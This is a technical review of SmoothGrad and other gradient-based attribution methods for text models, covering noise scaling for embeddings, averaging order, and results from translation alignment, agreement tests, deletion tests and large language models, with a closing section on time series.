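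The sign of a saliency score matters when some words support a prediction and others count against it. In one of Ding and colleagues' German sentences, the word *nur* ("only") has no counterpart in the English reference translation. The mean absolute gradient, which they take from earlier work by Jiwei Li and colleagues, still gave *nur* a high score for several English words, including "should". Gradient times embedding gave it a large negative score for "should", meaning that *nur* counted against that word. Ding and Koehn (2021) make the same point in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* with the phrase "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". When a model continues it with "are", the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" matter because they favour "is", but a norm cannot distinguish them from "companies", which favours "are".

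Gradient times embedding has a separate problem in BERT, which adds position and text-segment vectors to each token's embedding and then rescales the sum to a standard length. The sum's length before rescaling therefore doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the sum and their dot product is zero for every token. The gradient's dot product with the token's embedding alone can be nonzero, but it equals minus the dot product with the other two vectors combined, so it is hard to read as the word's own contribution.

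### Averaging before or after the norm

When the score is a norm, it also matters whether one averages the gradients or the scores. In *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) average the gradient vectors over the noisy copies and then take the squared norm. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) take the norm for each noisy copy and then average the norms. (When BERT splits a word into several tokens, Chiang and Lee give the word the highest of the tokens' scores.) Both studies call the result SmoothGrad.

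With $g_k$ for the gradient at noisy copy $k$, the two versions are

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k \Big\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert g_k\rVert$$

Averaging a word's gradients and then taking the norm can rank words in the opposite order from taking the norms and then averaging, even when the norms aren't squared. Suppose one word has the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ on two noisy copies, and another has $(0.5, 0)$ on both. Averaging first gives the words scores of 0 and 0.5, while taking norms first gives them 1 and 0.5. As with absolute values on images, taking the norm first keeps the fluctuations that signed averaging would cancel.

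Averaging first removes only part of the fluctuation when the number of copies is small. If $\mu$ is the true mean gradient and $V$ the variance of the gradient summed over all dimensions, then

$$\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_k\Big\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{V}{N}$$

Zhang and colleagues used 25 copies, so 1/25 of the fluctuation $V$ remains in the score. Each of an embedding's hundreds of dimensions adds to $V$, so the remaining fluctuation can still be as large as the signal.

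Gradient times embedding avoids the problem if the gradient is multiplied by the clean embedding. The product is linear in the gradient, so multiplying before or after averaging gives the same result. Multiplying by the noisy embedding adds a term to the average, equal to the squared noise level times the mean sum of the output's second derivatives with respect to that embedding. This term reflects the model's curvature rather than the word's vector.

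The order of averaging and taking the norm may also explain why SmoothGrad did little for norm-based scores in one test. Ding and Koehn checked whether the highest-scoring noun agreed with the verb a language model predicted. For a transformer, SmoothGrad raised the pass rate from 0.551 to 0.842 with gradient times embedding, but left it at about 0.6 with the norm. They attribute the norm's poor result to its lack of a sign. But they also describe SmoothGrad as averaging the scores, and norms can't cancel when averaged because they are never negative. Averaging the vectors before taking the norm would show how much of the failure comes from the order.

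### How much noise

The rule for images sets the noise level as a share of the input's range. At 15 percent, an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 gets a noise level of 0.15. If the image's root-mean-square value is 0.5, the noise is 0.3 times the signal.

The same setting adds far more noise to embeddings, relative to the signal. A formula in *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability* (2024) implies that an embedding's length is $\sqrt{d}$ times the root-mean-square of its $d$ numbers. BERT's base version has 768 dimensions, so the measured length of 1.410 means a root-mean-square of about 0.051. If the numbers are roughly Gaussian, the largest and smallest of the 15,360 numbers in a 20-token text differ by about eight times the root-mean-square, which gives a range of about 0.4. Fifteen percent of that range is 0.06, or 1.2 times the signal, and this ratio is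 four times the one for the image.

The rule also adds more noise to longer texts, because their embeddings contain more numbers and therefore more extreme values. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the noise would be about 0.95 times the signal for a single token and about 1.4 times for a 512-token document. A few unusually large numbers in the embeddings would raise these figures. Larger photographs do not get more noise in this way, because the image format limits pixel values.

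A fixed noise level has a different weakness, because the scale of embeddings varies between models. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports an average embedding length of 3.959 for another transformer with 768 dimensions, or about 0.14 per number, nearly three times BERT's value. Ding and colleagues used a noise level of 0.15, which would be three times the typical size of the numbers in BERT's embeddings and about equal to that in the other model. They use 0.15 as the standard deviation itself and attribute the value to *SmoothGrad*, which instead recommends 15 percent of the input's range. They support their choice with a tuning run of their transformer on 30 sentences from the German-English test set, where they also settled on 30 noisy copies.

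In their later study, Ding and Koehn again used 30 copies but set the *variance* of the noise to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix, and checked this on a small held-out set. For BERT, whose whole embedding matrix has a norm of about 245, this rule would give a standard deviation of about 6, more than a hundred times the signal. Their language models had other embeddings, but the norm of the matrix grows with the vocabulary in any model, so the paper probably doesn't describe exactly what they ran. If they meant the norm of a single embedding, the standard deviation for BERT would be 0.46, still nine times the signal.

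Zhang and colleagues say they chose the number of copies from 10, 25 and 50 using the first 100 sentences of their test set. Chiang and Lee mention $K$ copies and Gaussian noise but give no value for either. These descriptions are not enough to reproduce the attributions or compare the noise between the studies. Stating the noise as a multiple of the embeddings' root-mean-square would solve both problems.

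The same amount of noise may disturb different networks differently. Ding and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the scores spread over the source words in German-English translation, with the models forced to produce the reference translation. Entropy is low when a few words have most of the score.

| Model | No noise | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.89 | 2.59 |
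| LSTM (recurrent) | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
| Transformer | 1.91 | 2.63 | 2.76 | 2.85 |

Noise of 0.05 produced about three quarters of the transformer's total increase but only a tenth of the convolutional network's. For one example sentence with the transformer, Ding and colleagues judged 0.05 too weak to bring in information from beyond the input's immediate surroundings, and 0.3 so strong that the result was almost random. They were surprised that 0.15 worked for all three architectures.

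### Between the words

Adding Gaussian noise to a token's embedding always produces a vector that corresponds to no token, because the valid embeddings are a finite set of points. On images, *AdaptGrad* raises a similar objection, but only to the minority of noisy pixel values that fall outside the valid range. Embeddings also have no valid range to clip the noisy vectors to.

At the 15 percent setting, the noise moves a BERT embedding by about $0.06\times\sqrt{768} \approx 1.7$, slightly more than the length of the embedding itself. According to published measurements, two random BERT tokens are roughly 1.6 apart, so the noise moves a word about as far as the distance to an unrelated word.

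However, the noise almost never brings the embedding closer to another token than to the original. To do so, it would have to cover more than half the distance in that token's direction. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.06 in any single direction, so for a token 1.6 away it would have to exceed 13 standard deviations. Even for a close neighbour at a distance of 0.4, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The noisy copies of "good" are therefore points that match no token but are still nearest to "good", rather than a sample of "fine", "great" and "bad". The word is recoverable in principle even when the noise is 1.2 times the signal, but whether a model treats the noisy vector as the same word has to be tested.

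Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They changed the internal activations of six large language models and measured how much a late layer changed in response, but did not test SmoothGrad or any other attribution method. They normally rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, after an early layer and at the last token of a five-token prompt. Small rotations had almost no effect, which is known as an activation plateau, but the response rose beyond a certain angle.

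The direction mattered too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the difference in activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender had a stronger median effect than random directions at every angle. The main experiment asked whether a mixture of two directions is as effective as either direction alone. If the pure directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and a mixture with proportions set by $\varphi$ breaks it at $\alpha$, the data fit

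$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

A mixture is as effective as its components at $p = 2$ and less effective at higher values. The median $p$ was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones, and the result for concept directions held across all six models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this as a sign of error correction, in which the network damps interference between the many features it stores in the same space but still responds to each single feature. They acknowledge that plateaus could also come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal region.

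By the formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a perturbation only $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone, about 5 percent more at $p = 2.3$. Gaussian noise mixes far more than two features. If the formula also held for an even mixture of 100 such directions, the factor would be about 1.35, but the experiments tested only pairs.

If embeddings behave like these activations, a model would partly suppress SmoothGrad's random noise, so the noisy copies would affect it more like the original text than their distance suggests. The output also hardly changes within a plateau, so the gradient at the clean input could understate a word's importance, and the noise would have to be large enough to leave the plateau to correct this. That would fit Ding and colleagues' impression that 0.05 was too little for their transformer. Both inferences are uncertain because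 SmoothGrad changes all tokens at once, before the first layer, and uses the gradient instead of the size of the response.

### Averaging over real texts

Other methods alter the text using only tokens in the model's vocabulary. Chiang and Lee also tested occlusion, which replaces one word with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during training, and a version of LIME that deletes random words. The equivalence between SmoothGrad and C-LIME depends on Gaussian noise, so it doesn't extend to this version. Deleting words measures the effect of removing them rather than the effect of slightly changing their embeddings, which is what the gradient measures.

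Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution (LAFA), a method by Zhang and colleagues, still uses gradients but replaces the noisy copies with similar texts from the dataset. It assumes that similar texts have the same important features. For example, if a model predicts computer prices from product descriptions, the gradient for one description might miss the memory size, while the gradients for similar descriptions identify it.

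LAFA finds the neighbours by comparing texts in one of the explained model's own hidden layers and keeping those within a set distance. Zhang and colleagues avoid a separate sentence encoder because it would bring a second black box into the explanation. The method then computes a gradient score for every token in every neighbour. Averaging these position by position would make no sense, since the fifth word of one text has nothing to do with the fifth word of another, so LAFA matches words by similarity. If $m_i$ is the gradient score of word $w_i$ in the original text, its new score is

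$$m_i + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{k=1}^{T_j} m_{j,k}\;\kappa(w_i, w_{j,k})$$

Here $M$ is the number of neighbours, $T_j$ the length of neighbour $j$, and $m_{j,k}$ the gradient score of its $k$-th word. The function $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two word embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the neighbours. In the price experiment, $\kappa$ treated only identical words as similar.

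Zhang and colleagues argue that the method stays faithful because the neighbours come from the model's training data. This is not a strong argument, because the neighbours' gradients describe how the model handles other texts, and a word can decide the prediction in those texts without deciding it in the one being explained. The added term also ignores context, because it depends only on the word's embedding. If "not" occurs twice in a review, once where it decides the prediction and once in an aside, both get the same addition.

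Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having informative neighbours. For movie reviews, the nearest sentences often shared no similar words with the original, so they discarded distant ones. They also used only neighbours of the same sentiment class, because a word's role can reverse between classes. On the 100 reviews used for tuning, adding neighbours to the plain gradient raised the correlation with human word ratings from 0.457 to 0.458 at best. Embedding noise alone raised it to 0.481, and adding neighbours to the noise raised it to 0.490. Most of the gain on these reviews therefore came from random vectors that correspond to no word, and little came from staying close to real text.

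## Gradient smoothing tested on text models

The most detailed tests of SmoothGrad on text come from two studies by overlapping teams, Ding and colleagues on translation models and Ding and Koehn on language models. In both, smoothing greatly improved explanations of transformers when they used signed scores. Results are mixed for other architectures and for unsigned scores, and few tests cover large language models.

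### Word alignment in translation

When a model translates German into English, most English words correspond to one or two German words. Linguists call this correspondence word alignment, and Ding and colleagues used it to judge attributions. For each word the model produced, they scored all the source words and compared the links implied by the top scores with links drawn by human annotators.

Annotators mark some links as sure and others as only possible. With $S$ for the sure links, $P$ for all links that are sure or possible, and $A$ for the links that the method proposes, the alignment error rate is

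$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A\cap S| + |A\cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If a sentence has ten sure links and no others, and a method proposes ten links of which seven are right, the error rate is $1 - 14/20$, or 30 percent.

Ding and colleagues trained convolutional, LSTM and transformer models to translate between English and each of German, French and Romanian, in both directions. In the main experiment, they forced the models to produce the reference translation because the annotators had aligned that translation with the source. They also tested attention weights, which researchers had often read as alignments because they measure how much a model draws on each source word when it produces an output word. As a control, Ding and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the same noisy copies. The table gives the error rates in percent for 508 German-English sentence pairs (lower is better).

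| Explanation | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention weights, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times embedding | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times embedding, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

With gradient times embedding, smoothing lowered the error for all three architectures in all six translation directions. The transformer's error fell most, by 33 to 47 points depending on the direction. Ding and colleagues had tuned the noise on 30 of the German-English test sentences, but that tuning cannot explain the gains in the other five directions. The smoothed convolutional model did slightly better than fast-align (28.4 percent error), a standard alignment program, but not as well as the older GIZA++ (21.0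 percent).

Averaging over noisy inputs does not improve every explanation. In the attention control, it raised the LSTM's error in all six directions. It raised the transformer's error in three directions and lowered it in the other three, by at most 5.6 points, so the noise alone accounts for little of the transformer's gain.

The results for the mean absolute gradient are harder to interpret. On the convolutional model, smoothing made it worse in five of the six directions, as one might expect, because fluctuations in this score cannot cancel. On the transformer, smoothing improved it in all six, making it about as accurate as gradient times embedding. If Ding and colleagues averaged the scores of the noisy copies, as they describe, cancellation cannot explain this gain, and the noisy copies must have supplied something that the gradient at the clean input lacked. Ding and colleagues draw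 the same conclusion from a sentence in which smoothing raised the German *wir* from a very low score for its translation "we" to the highest.

They give two reasons why this could happen. In a highly nonlinear model, the gradient at one point may represent the surroundings poorly. A gradient can also vanish where the model is "saturated", meaning that it is already certain. Certainty about the output word is not enough to explain the errors, however. For an output word $t$ with probability $p_t$, and with $z_k$ for the model's raw score for word $k$,

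$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\sum_{k\neq t}\frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\nabla (z_t - z_k)$$

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ approaches zero as the model becomes certain, but it shrinks the scores of all source words equally, so their order stays the same. Saturation inside the network, for instance in the attention layers, could still change the order.

In a second experiment, the models produced their own translations, and an automatic aligner supplied the reference links. Errors were generally lower, probably because the models translate more literally than people do. Smoothing again cut the transformer's error, from 76.7 to 26.6 percent.

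A low alignment error shows that an explanation is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model may correctly use a word that no annotator would link. To choose between "is" and "are", for example, it needs the subject. After smoothing, the transformer still had a higher error than the convolutional model, which could mean either that the explanation was less accurate or that the transformer used more of the sentence. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's errors from the method's, or either from the ambiguity of alignment. They suggest that later studies use a task with a clearer right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

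### Agreement in language models

Ding and Koehn took up that suggestion. Suppose a language model is given "the consultant that loves the parents" and has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. "Consultant" is the cue, a noun with the same grammatical number as the correct verb, and "parents" is the attractor, a noun with the other number. If the model predicts a singular verb, the explanation passes when the highest-scoring cue scores above the highest-scoring attractor. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, the highest-scoring attractor must score above the highest-scoring cue.

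In "At the polling station people vote", the number of "vote" comes from "people", but its meaning comes from "polling station". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural, so that the gradient would not reflect the choice of verb. They did the same for gender, using sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where the model has to choose between a feminine and a masculine pronoun.

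They built four test sets. Penn Treebank (1,448 cases from news text) and Syneval (6,280 constructed sentences) test grammatical number, while CoNLL (586 passages, often several hundred words long) and Winobias (1,000 constructed sentences) test gender. The models were an LSTM, a 16-layer transformer, and a QRNN, a recurrent network that replaces some recurrent steps with convolutions. The table gives the share of cases passed when the score is gradient times embedding. A random ranking would pass about half.

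| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
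| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in 11 of the 12 comparisons and did best of the three methods on the transformer throughout. The exception is the QRNN on CoNLL, where smoothing lowered the pass rate from 0.669 to 0.503. (The plain gradient's rate is higher than both of the parts printed for it, 0.638 for correct predictions and 0.546 for wrong ones. The 0.546 is probably a misprint for 0.746, which would give the printed total.)

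SmoothGrad's failure on the QRNN is consistent with a bias towards recent words. In CoNLL, the person mentioned last before the pronoun is always an attractor, and SmoothGrad passed 44 percent of the cases in which the QRNN chose the correct gender and 67 percent of those in which it chose the wrong one. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients in recurrent networks fade with distance. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM is also recurrent, and smoothing raised its pass rate on the same passages from 0.288 to 0.799.

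When Ding and Koehn used the gradient norm as the score, smoothing lowered the pass rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually slightly. This matches the translation study only for the convolutional model, although Ding and Koehn see the two studies as agreeing. In translation, smoothing enormously improved the transformer's unsigned score. The tasks may explain the difference. The most influential source word in translation is usually the right one, so a method can succeed without identifying the direction of influence, but in the agreement test only the sign distinguishes a cue from an equally influential attractor.

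An explanation can pass the agreement test without being faithful to the model. A rule that gives +1 to every noun whose number matches the predicted verb, −1 to every other noun and 0 to the remaining words would pass every case without using any information about how the model reached its prediction. SmoothGrad does not have access to grammatical labels, so its high pass rates do show that the gradients carry information about number, but not that the highlighted noun decided the particular prediction. Ding and Koehn give an example in which the model correctly predicts a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three methods attribute the prediction to a singular noun that is not the subject, which can only be "recovery". The methods may be wrong, or the model may have reached the right answer from the wrong noun. The test cannot distinguish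 these possibilities because it counts both "fact" and "recovery" as cues.

### Changed words and smaller models

Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness separately, by checking whether an explanation stays the same when the model should still be deciding in the same way. To test input consistency, they replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy", and correlated the scores of all the words before and after the replacement. To test model consistency, they trained a smaller network to imitate the original and correlated the two networks' explanations of the same text. The smaller transformer had 4 layers instead of 16, while the smaller recurrent networks had only one layer fewer than the originals.

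The table shows the mean correlation for the plain gradient and then for SmoothGrad, when explaining the expected prediction.

| Model | Nouns replaced, Syneval | Nouns replaced, Winobias | Smaller model, Penn Treebank | Smaller model, CoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.532 → 0.481 | 0.447 → 0.560 | 0.325 → 0.242 | 0.301 → 0.190 |
| QRNN | 0.226 → 0.166 | 0.566 → 0.184 | 0.208 → 0.043 | 0.147 → 0.010 |
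| Transformer | 0.367 → 0.604 | 0.545 → 0.775 | 0.160 → 0.584 | 0.289 → 0.688 |

Smoothing made the transformer's explanations much more consistent and the QRNN's less consistent. For the LSTM, smoothing raised the pass rate in every agreement test but mostly lowered consistency. An explanation can therefore rank the right noun first even when its scores for the rest of the sentence are erratic.

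Averaging over noise tends to raise robustness scores automatically, but this bias does not easily explain the transformer's gains. The bias applies when inputs are close together relative to the noise, and a different noun is usually far away in embedding space. If the noise was as large as the published settings imply, some of the agreement would be automatic. However, the same settings made the QRNN less consistent, so the result must also depend on the model.

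An explanation can also be consistent without being faithful. The rule that scores nouns by number would have a perfect correlation in both tests, since the replacement nouns have the same number and the smaller model is explained on the same prediction. It could pass every test in the study without using a network. The tests are therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them, and the QRNN's correlations of 0.043 and 0.010 are good grounds for rejecting its explanations.

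Results for one model may not carry over to another. Ding and Koehn varied the depth and width of their transformers and found noisy trends. On Penn Treebank, SmoothGrad tended to do better on shallower models and Integrated Gradients on deeper ones, although SmoothGrad still led at 16 layers.

### Scrambling the weights

A parameter-randomization check would detect a rule whose explanations don't depend on the network. The check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. Some well-known methods fail this check on images because their maps mainly trace outlines in the image.

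Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared image and text data in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. Their text model was a BERT classifier that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. They explained it using Integrated Gradients, with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and a blank baseline. For both versions, the median similarity to the original explanation fell to about zero once they began to scramble the network.

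On an image classifier, the gradient multiplied by the input kept much of its original structure even when the weights were random, because the multiplication copies the picture into the map regardless of what the network does. Multiplying by the input has less effect in text, because a token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions. Their values have no visible structure, and their positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

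Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied SmoothGrad only to images, where the smoothed maps without the factor did change with the weights. For text, one can only argue by analogy. SmoothGrad averages gradients of the scrambled network, and averaging would not preserve the original explanation, so SmoothGrad should pass the test. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still rank the words wrongly.

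The same experiment shows that explanations of a trained model and a nearly random one can be almost equally robust, so robustness alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. For Integrated Gradients without the factor, the largest change in the explanation under tiny perturbations stayed between 0.033 and 0.035 as BERT went from intact to almost completely scrambled.

### Words that people mark

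Another common standard is the human rationale, the set of words that people mark as the reason for a label. Chiang and Lee used the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect rationales for 100 sentences from film reviews, with seven different sets of instructions and three annotators for each set. For every explanation method, they took as many top-scoring words as the annotators had marked on average and used Cohen's kappa to measure their overlap with the rationales. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

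Smoothing made no visible difference on BERT. Across the seven instructions, kappa was between 0.39 and 0.42 for the plain gradient and between 0.40 and 0.43 for SmoothGrad. Chiang and Lee averaged gradient norms, which cannot cancel, so their result does not show how smoothing affects a signed score. In the film-review experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who averaged the gradient vectors first, embedding noise slightly improved the match with human ratings.

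The annotators' instructions changed the ranking of the methods, although the model and the explanations stayed the same. When annotators had to mark words whose removal would make them less confident of the reviewer's opinion, they marked 21 percent of the words, and Integrated Gradients matched their choices best (0.47, against 0.42 for SmoothGrad). When examples encouraged them to mark whole phrases, they marked 45 percent, and Integrated Gradients scored lower than SmoothGrad (0.34 against 0.41). The quality of the annotations also varied. In a pilot on another dataset, the least selective group of workers marked no words in about 17 percent of their answers, which the instructions had ruled out.

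Even better-annotated rationales would not test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If a classifier has learned that films with a certain actor get good reviews, a faithful explanation would highlight the actor's name and score lower against the rationales than an unfaithful one that highlighted "wonderful".

### Deleting words

Deletion tests avoid this problem because they measure the model's own response to missing words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for language models, uses several versions. One deletes the most important tokens first, another the least important first, and a third measures the area between the two resulting curves. (The paper describes a larger area under the probability curve as better when the most important tokens go first. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly and the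 area should be small.)

As with images, the prediction may change after a deletion only because the damaged input is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining on damaged inputs, but retraining a large language model for every attribution method would take too much compute.

Redundancy causes errors in the other direction. A classifier may use both adjectives in "a dull and tedious film", yet its prediction may barely change when either one is deleted. Deleting one word at a time would then make both seem unimportant. The gradient could still be large for both, since it measures the effect of a small change, and the mismatch would count against the gradient.

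Some newer tests remove words only partly. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues reject complete removal as an inaccurate measure of faithfulness, so *EvalxNLP* (2025), their toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers, uses soft versions of the removal tests. These randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding, keeping more of the embedding for tokens with high scores.

Soft deletion has its own bias, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). Suppose the test keeps each part of an embedding with a probability equal to the token's score. A method whose scores average 0.8 then keeps about 80 percent of the text, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20 percent. The model's prediction will change less in the first case, even if both methods rank the words identically. The paper proposes comparing methods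 at equal amounts of retained information.

This bias matters particularly for SmoothGrad because smoothing spread the scores over more words in the translation experiments. If a test scales the scores so that the highest is 1, a flatter distribution has a higher average, so the test would keep more of the text with smoothing. SmoothGrad would then look better when the test measures whether the important words suffice for the prediction, and worse when it measures whether damaging them changes the prediction.

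Deletion tests still give more direct evidence of faithfulness than human-chosen cues do, because their results depend on the model. A method that ranked words without using the model would score well only if the model happened to rely on the same words. A good deletion score supports the claim that the top-ranked words matter to the model on damaged text. The evidence for faithfulness is stronger if the explanation methods rank in the same order under several kinds of damage.

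### Large language models

Published assessments of SmoothGrad on large language models seem to conflict. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) conclude from their own comparisons that both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are unsuccessful on large transformers. They tested the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, as well as vision transformers. They recommend a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network so that each layer's shares add up to the same total, and they report that it is far more faithful than existing methods.

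They also observe that visible noise in the attributions is a problem in vision transformers but not in language models. If the same holds for plain gradients, smoothing has less noise to remove in language models. Ding and colleagues, however, described the plain gradients of their translation transformer as extremely noisy. Both observations may be correct, since they concern different models and attribution methods.

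A more favourable result comes from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, who used attributions to change a model's behaviour. Their method, tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, works as follows:

1. Take 50 questions, each with a preferred and an undesirable answer, and compute each token's attribution for the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.
2. Replace the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer with a neutral baseline and record how the model's internal activations change. Do the same for the three that most favour the undesirable answer.
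3. Extract a common direction from these changes and add it to the activations whenever the model answers new questions.

The method normally uses Integrated Gradients to choose the tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues also tried alternatives. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context.

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
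|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on all three tests. It beat a random choice of tokens by an average of 5.4 points, about twice the plain gradient's 2.6. This evidence is indirect because tokens can be useful for steering without having decided the original answers, and even random tokens improved the average by 2.7 points. The table also gives no margins of error.

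The two findings are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues found SmoothGrad better than the plain gradient, and Achtibat and colleagues found it inadequate in a comparison that included their own method. Integrated Gradients had the higher average on Llama, which has 32 layers. This fits the tendency Ding and Koehn saw in deeper models, but the tasks are too different for this result to confirm it.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies needs 30 forward and backward passes for each output token it explains, or 15,000 for a 500-token answer. Relevance propagation needs roughly one backward pass per token, and Achtibat and colleagues present this efficiency as one of its main advantages.

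Later work has continued in that direction. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, extend relevance propagation to positional encoding, which represents token order in a transformer. *HETA* names the method GiLOT as its strongest competitor. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models, and its comparison methods include gradient times embedding, occlusion, and ReAgent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives. None of this work settles whether smoothing with a well-chosen noise level gives more faithful attributions for a large language model than the plain gradient does.

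### Toolkits

Software for explaining text models does not consistently include SmoothGrad. AllenNLP Interpret offered it in 2019, but it is not one of the eight methods built into EvalxNLP, which users can extend. Those eight are the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation, LIME and two variants of SHAP, a method based on game theory. In Dhaini and colleagues' case study on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations and SHAP matched human rationales most closely.

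Anna Hedström, who co-wrote the NoiseGrad paper, is the first author of Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. A tutorial by Sereda shows how Quantus might work on text, but warns that the example does not work yet. The tutorial compares only the gradient norm and Integrated Gradients, on eight film-review sentences, and measures only how much the explanations change when the text contains spelling mistakes. For Integrated Gradients, the average change was 0.237 and the largest was 0.190. An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same values, so the two figures must come from different random misspellings. Results vary too much between such small samples to compare the methods reliably.

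## Adding noise to time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand. The measurements are already numbers, so SmoothGrad can add Gaussian noise directly to them rather than to embeddings. The result is one score per time step, or one per channel at each time step if the model receives several quantities. However, adding noise independently to each measurement can produce a series unlike anything in the training data, and the rule for setting the noise level on images can fail badly on time series.

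### Noise between neighbouring steps

Neighbouring values in a series are often close together. A sine wave with amplitude 1 and a period of 100 steps changes by at most 0.063 from one step to the next. Its range is 2, so noise at 20 percent of the range has a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt2 \approx 0.57$, nine times the wave's largest step. The wave is still visible in a plot of the noisy series, but the changes between steps are almost entirely noise.

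This matters for models that rely on those changes. Suppose a forecasting model predicts that the next value will equal the last one, $x_T$, but adds a surge if the series has just jumped by more than 0.2:

$$f(x) = x_T + 5\max(0,\; x_T - x_{T-1} - 0.2)$$

On the clean wave, no step comes near 0.2, so the gradient is 1 for the last value and 0 for the one before it. At the steepest point of the wave, independent noise pushes the last step above 0.2 in about 40 percent of the copies. In those copies, the gradients are 6 and −5. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over all copies and gives scores of 3.0 and −2.0, so most of the explanation reflects jumps that are not in the series. The noise also raises the average forecast by 0.82, nearly the full amplitude of the wave.

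The noise would do no harm if the model simply used the difference $x_T - x_{T-1}$, which is linear. It also matters less for a series that is already erratic. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses synthetic series generated by seven processes. In one of them, every value is an independent Gaussian draw, so adding more independent noise produces the same kind of series. In the autoregressive processes, each value depends on earlier ones, and the added noise weakens that dependence.

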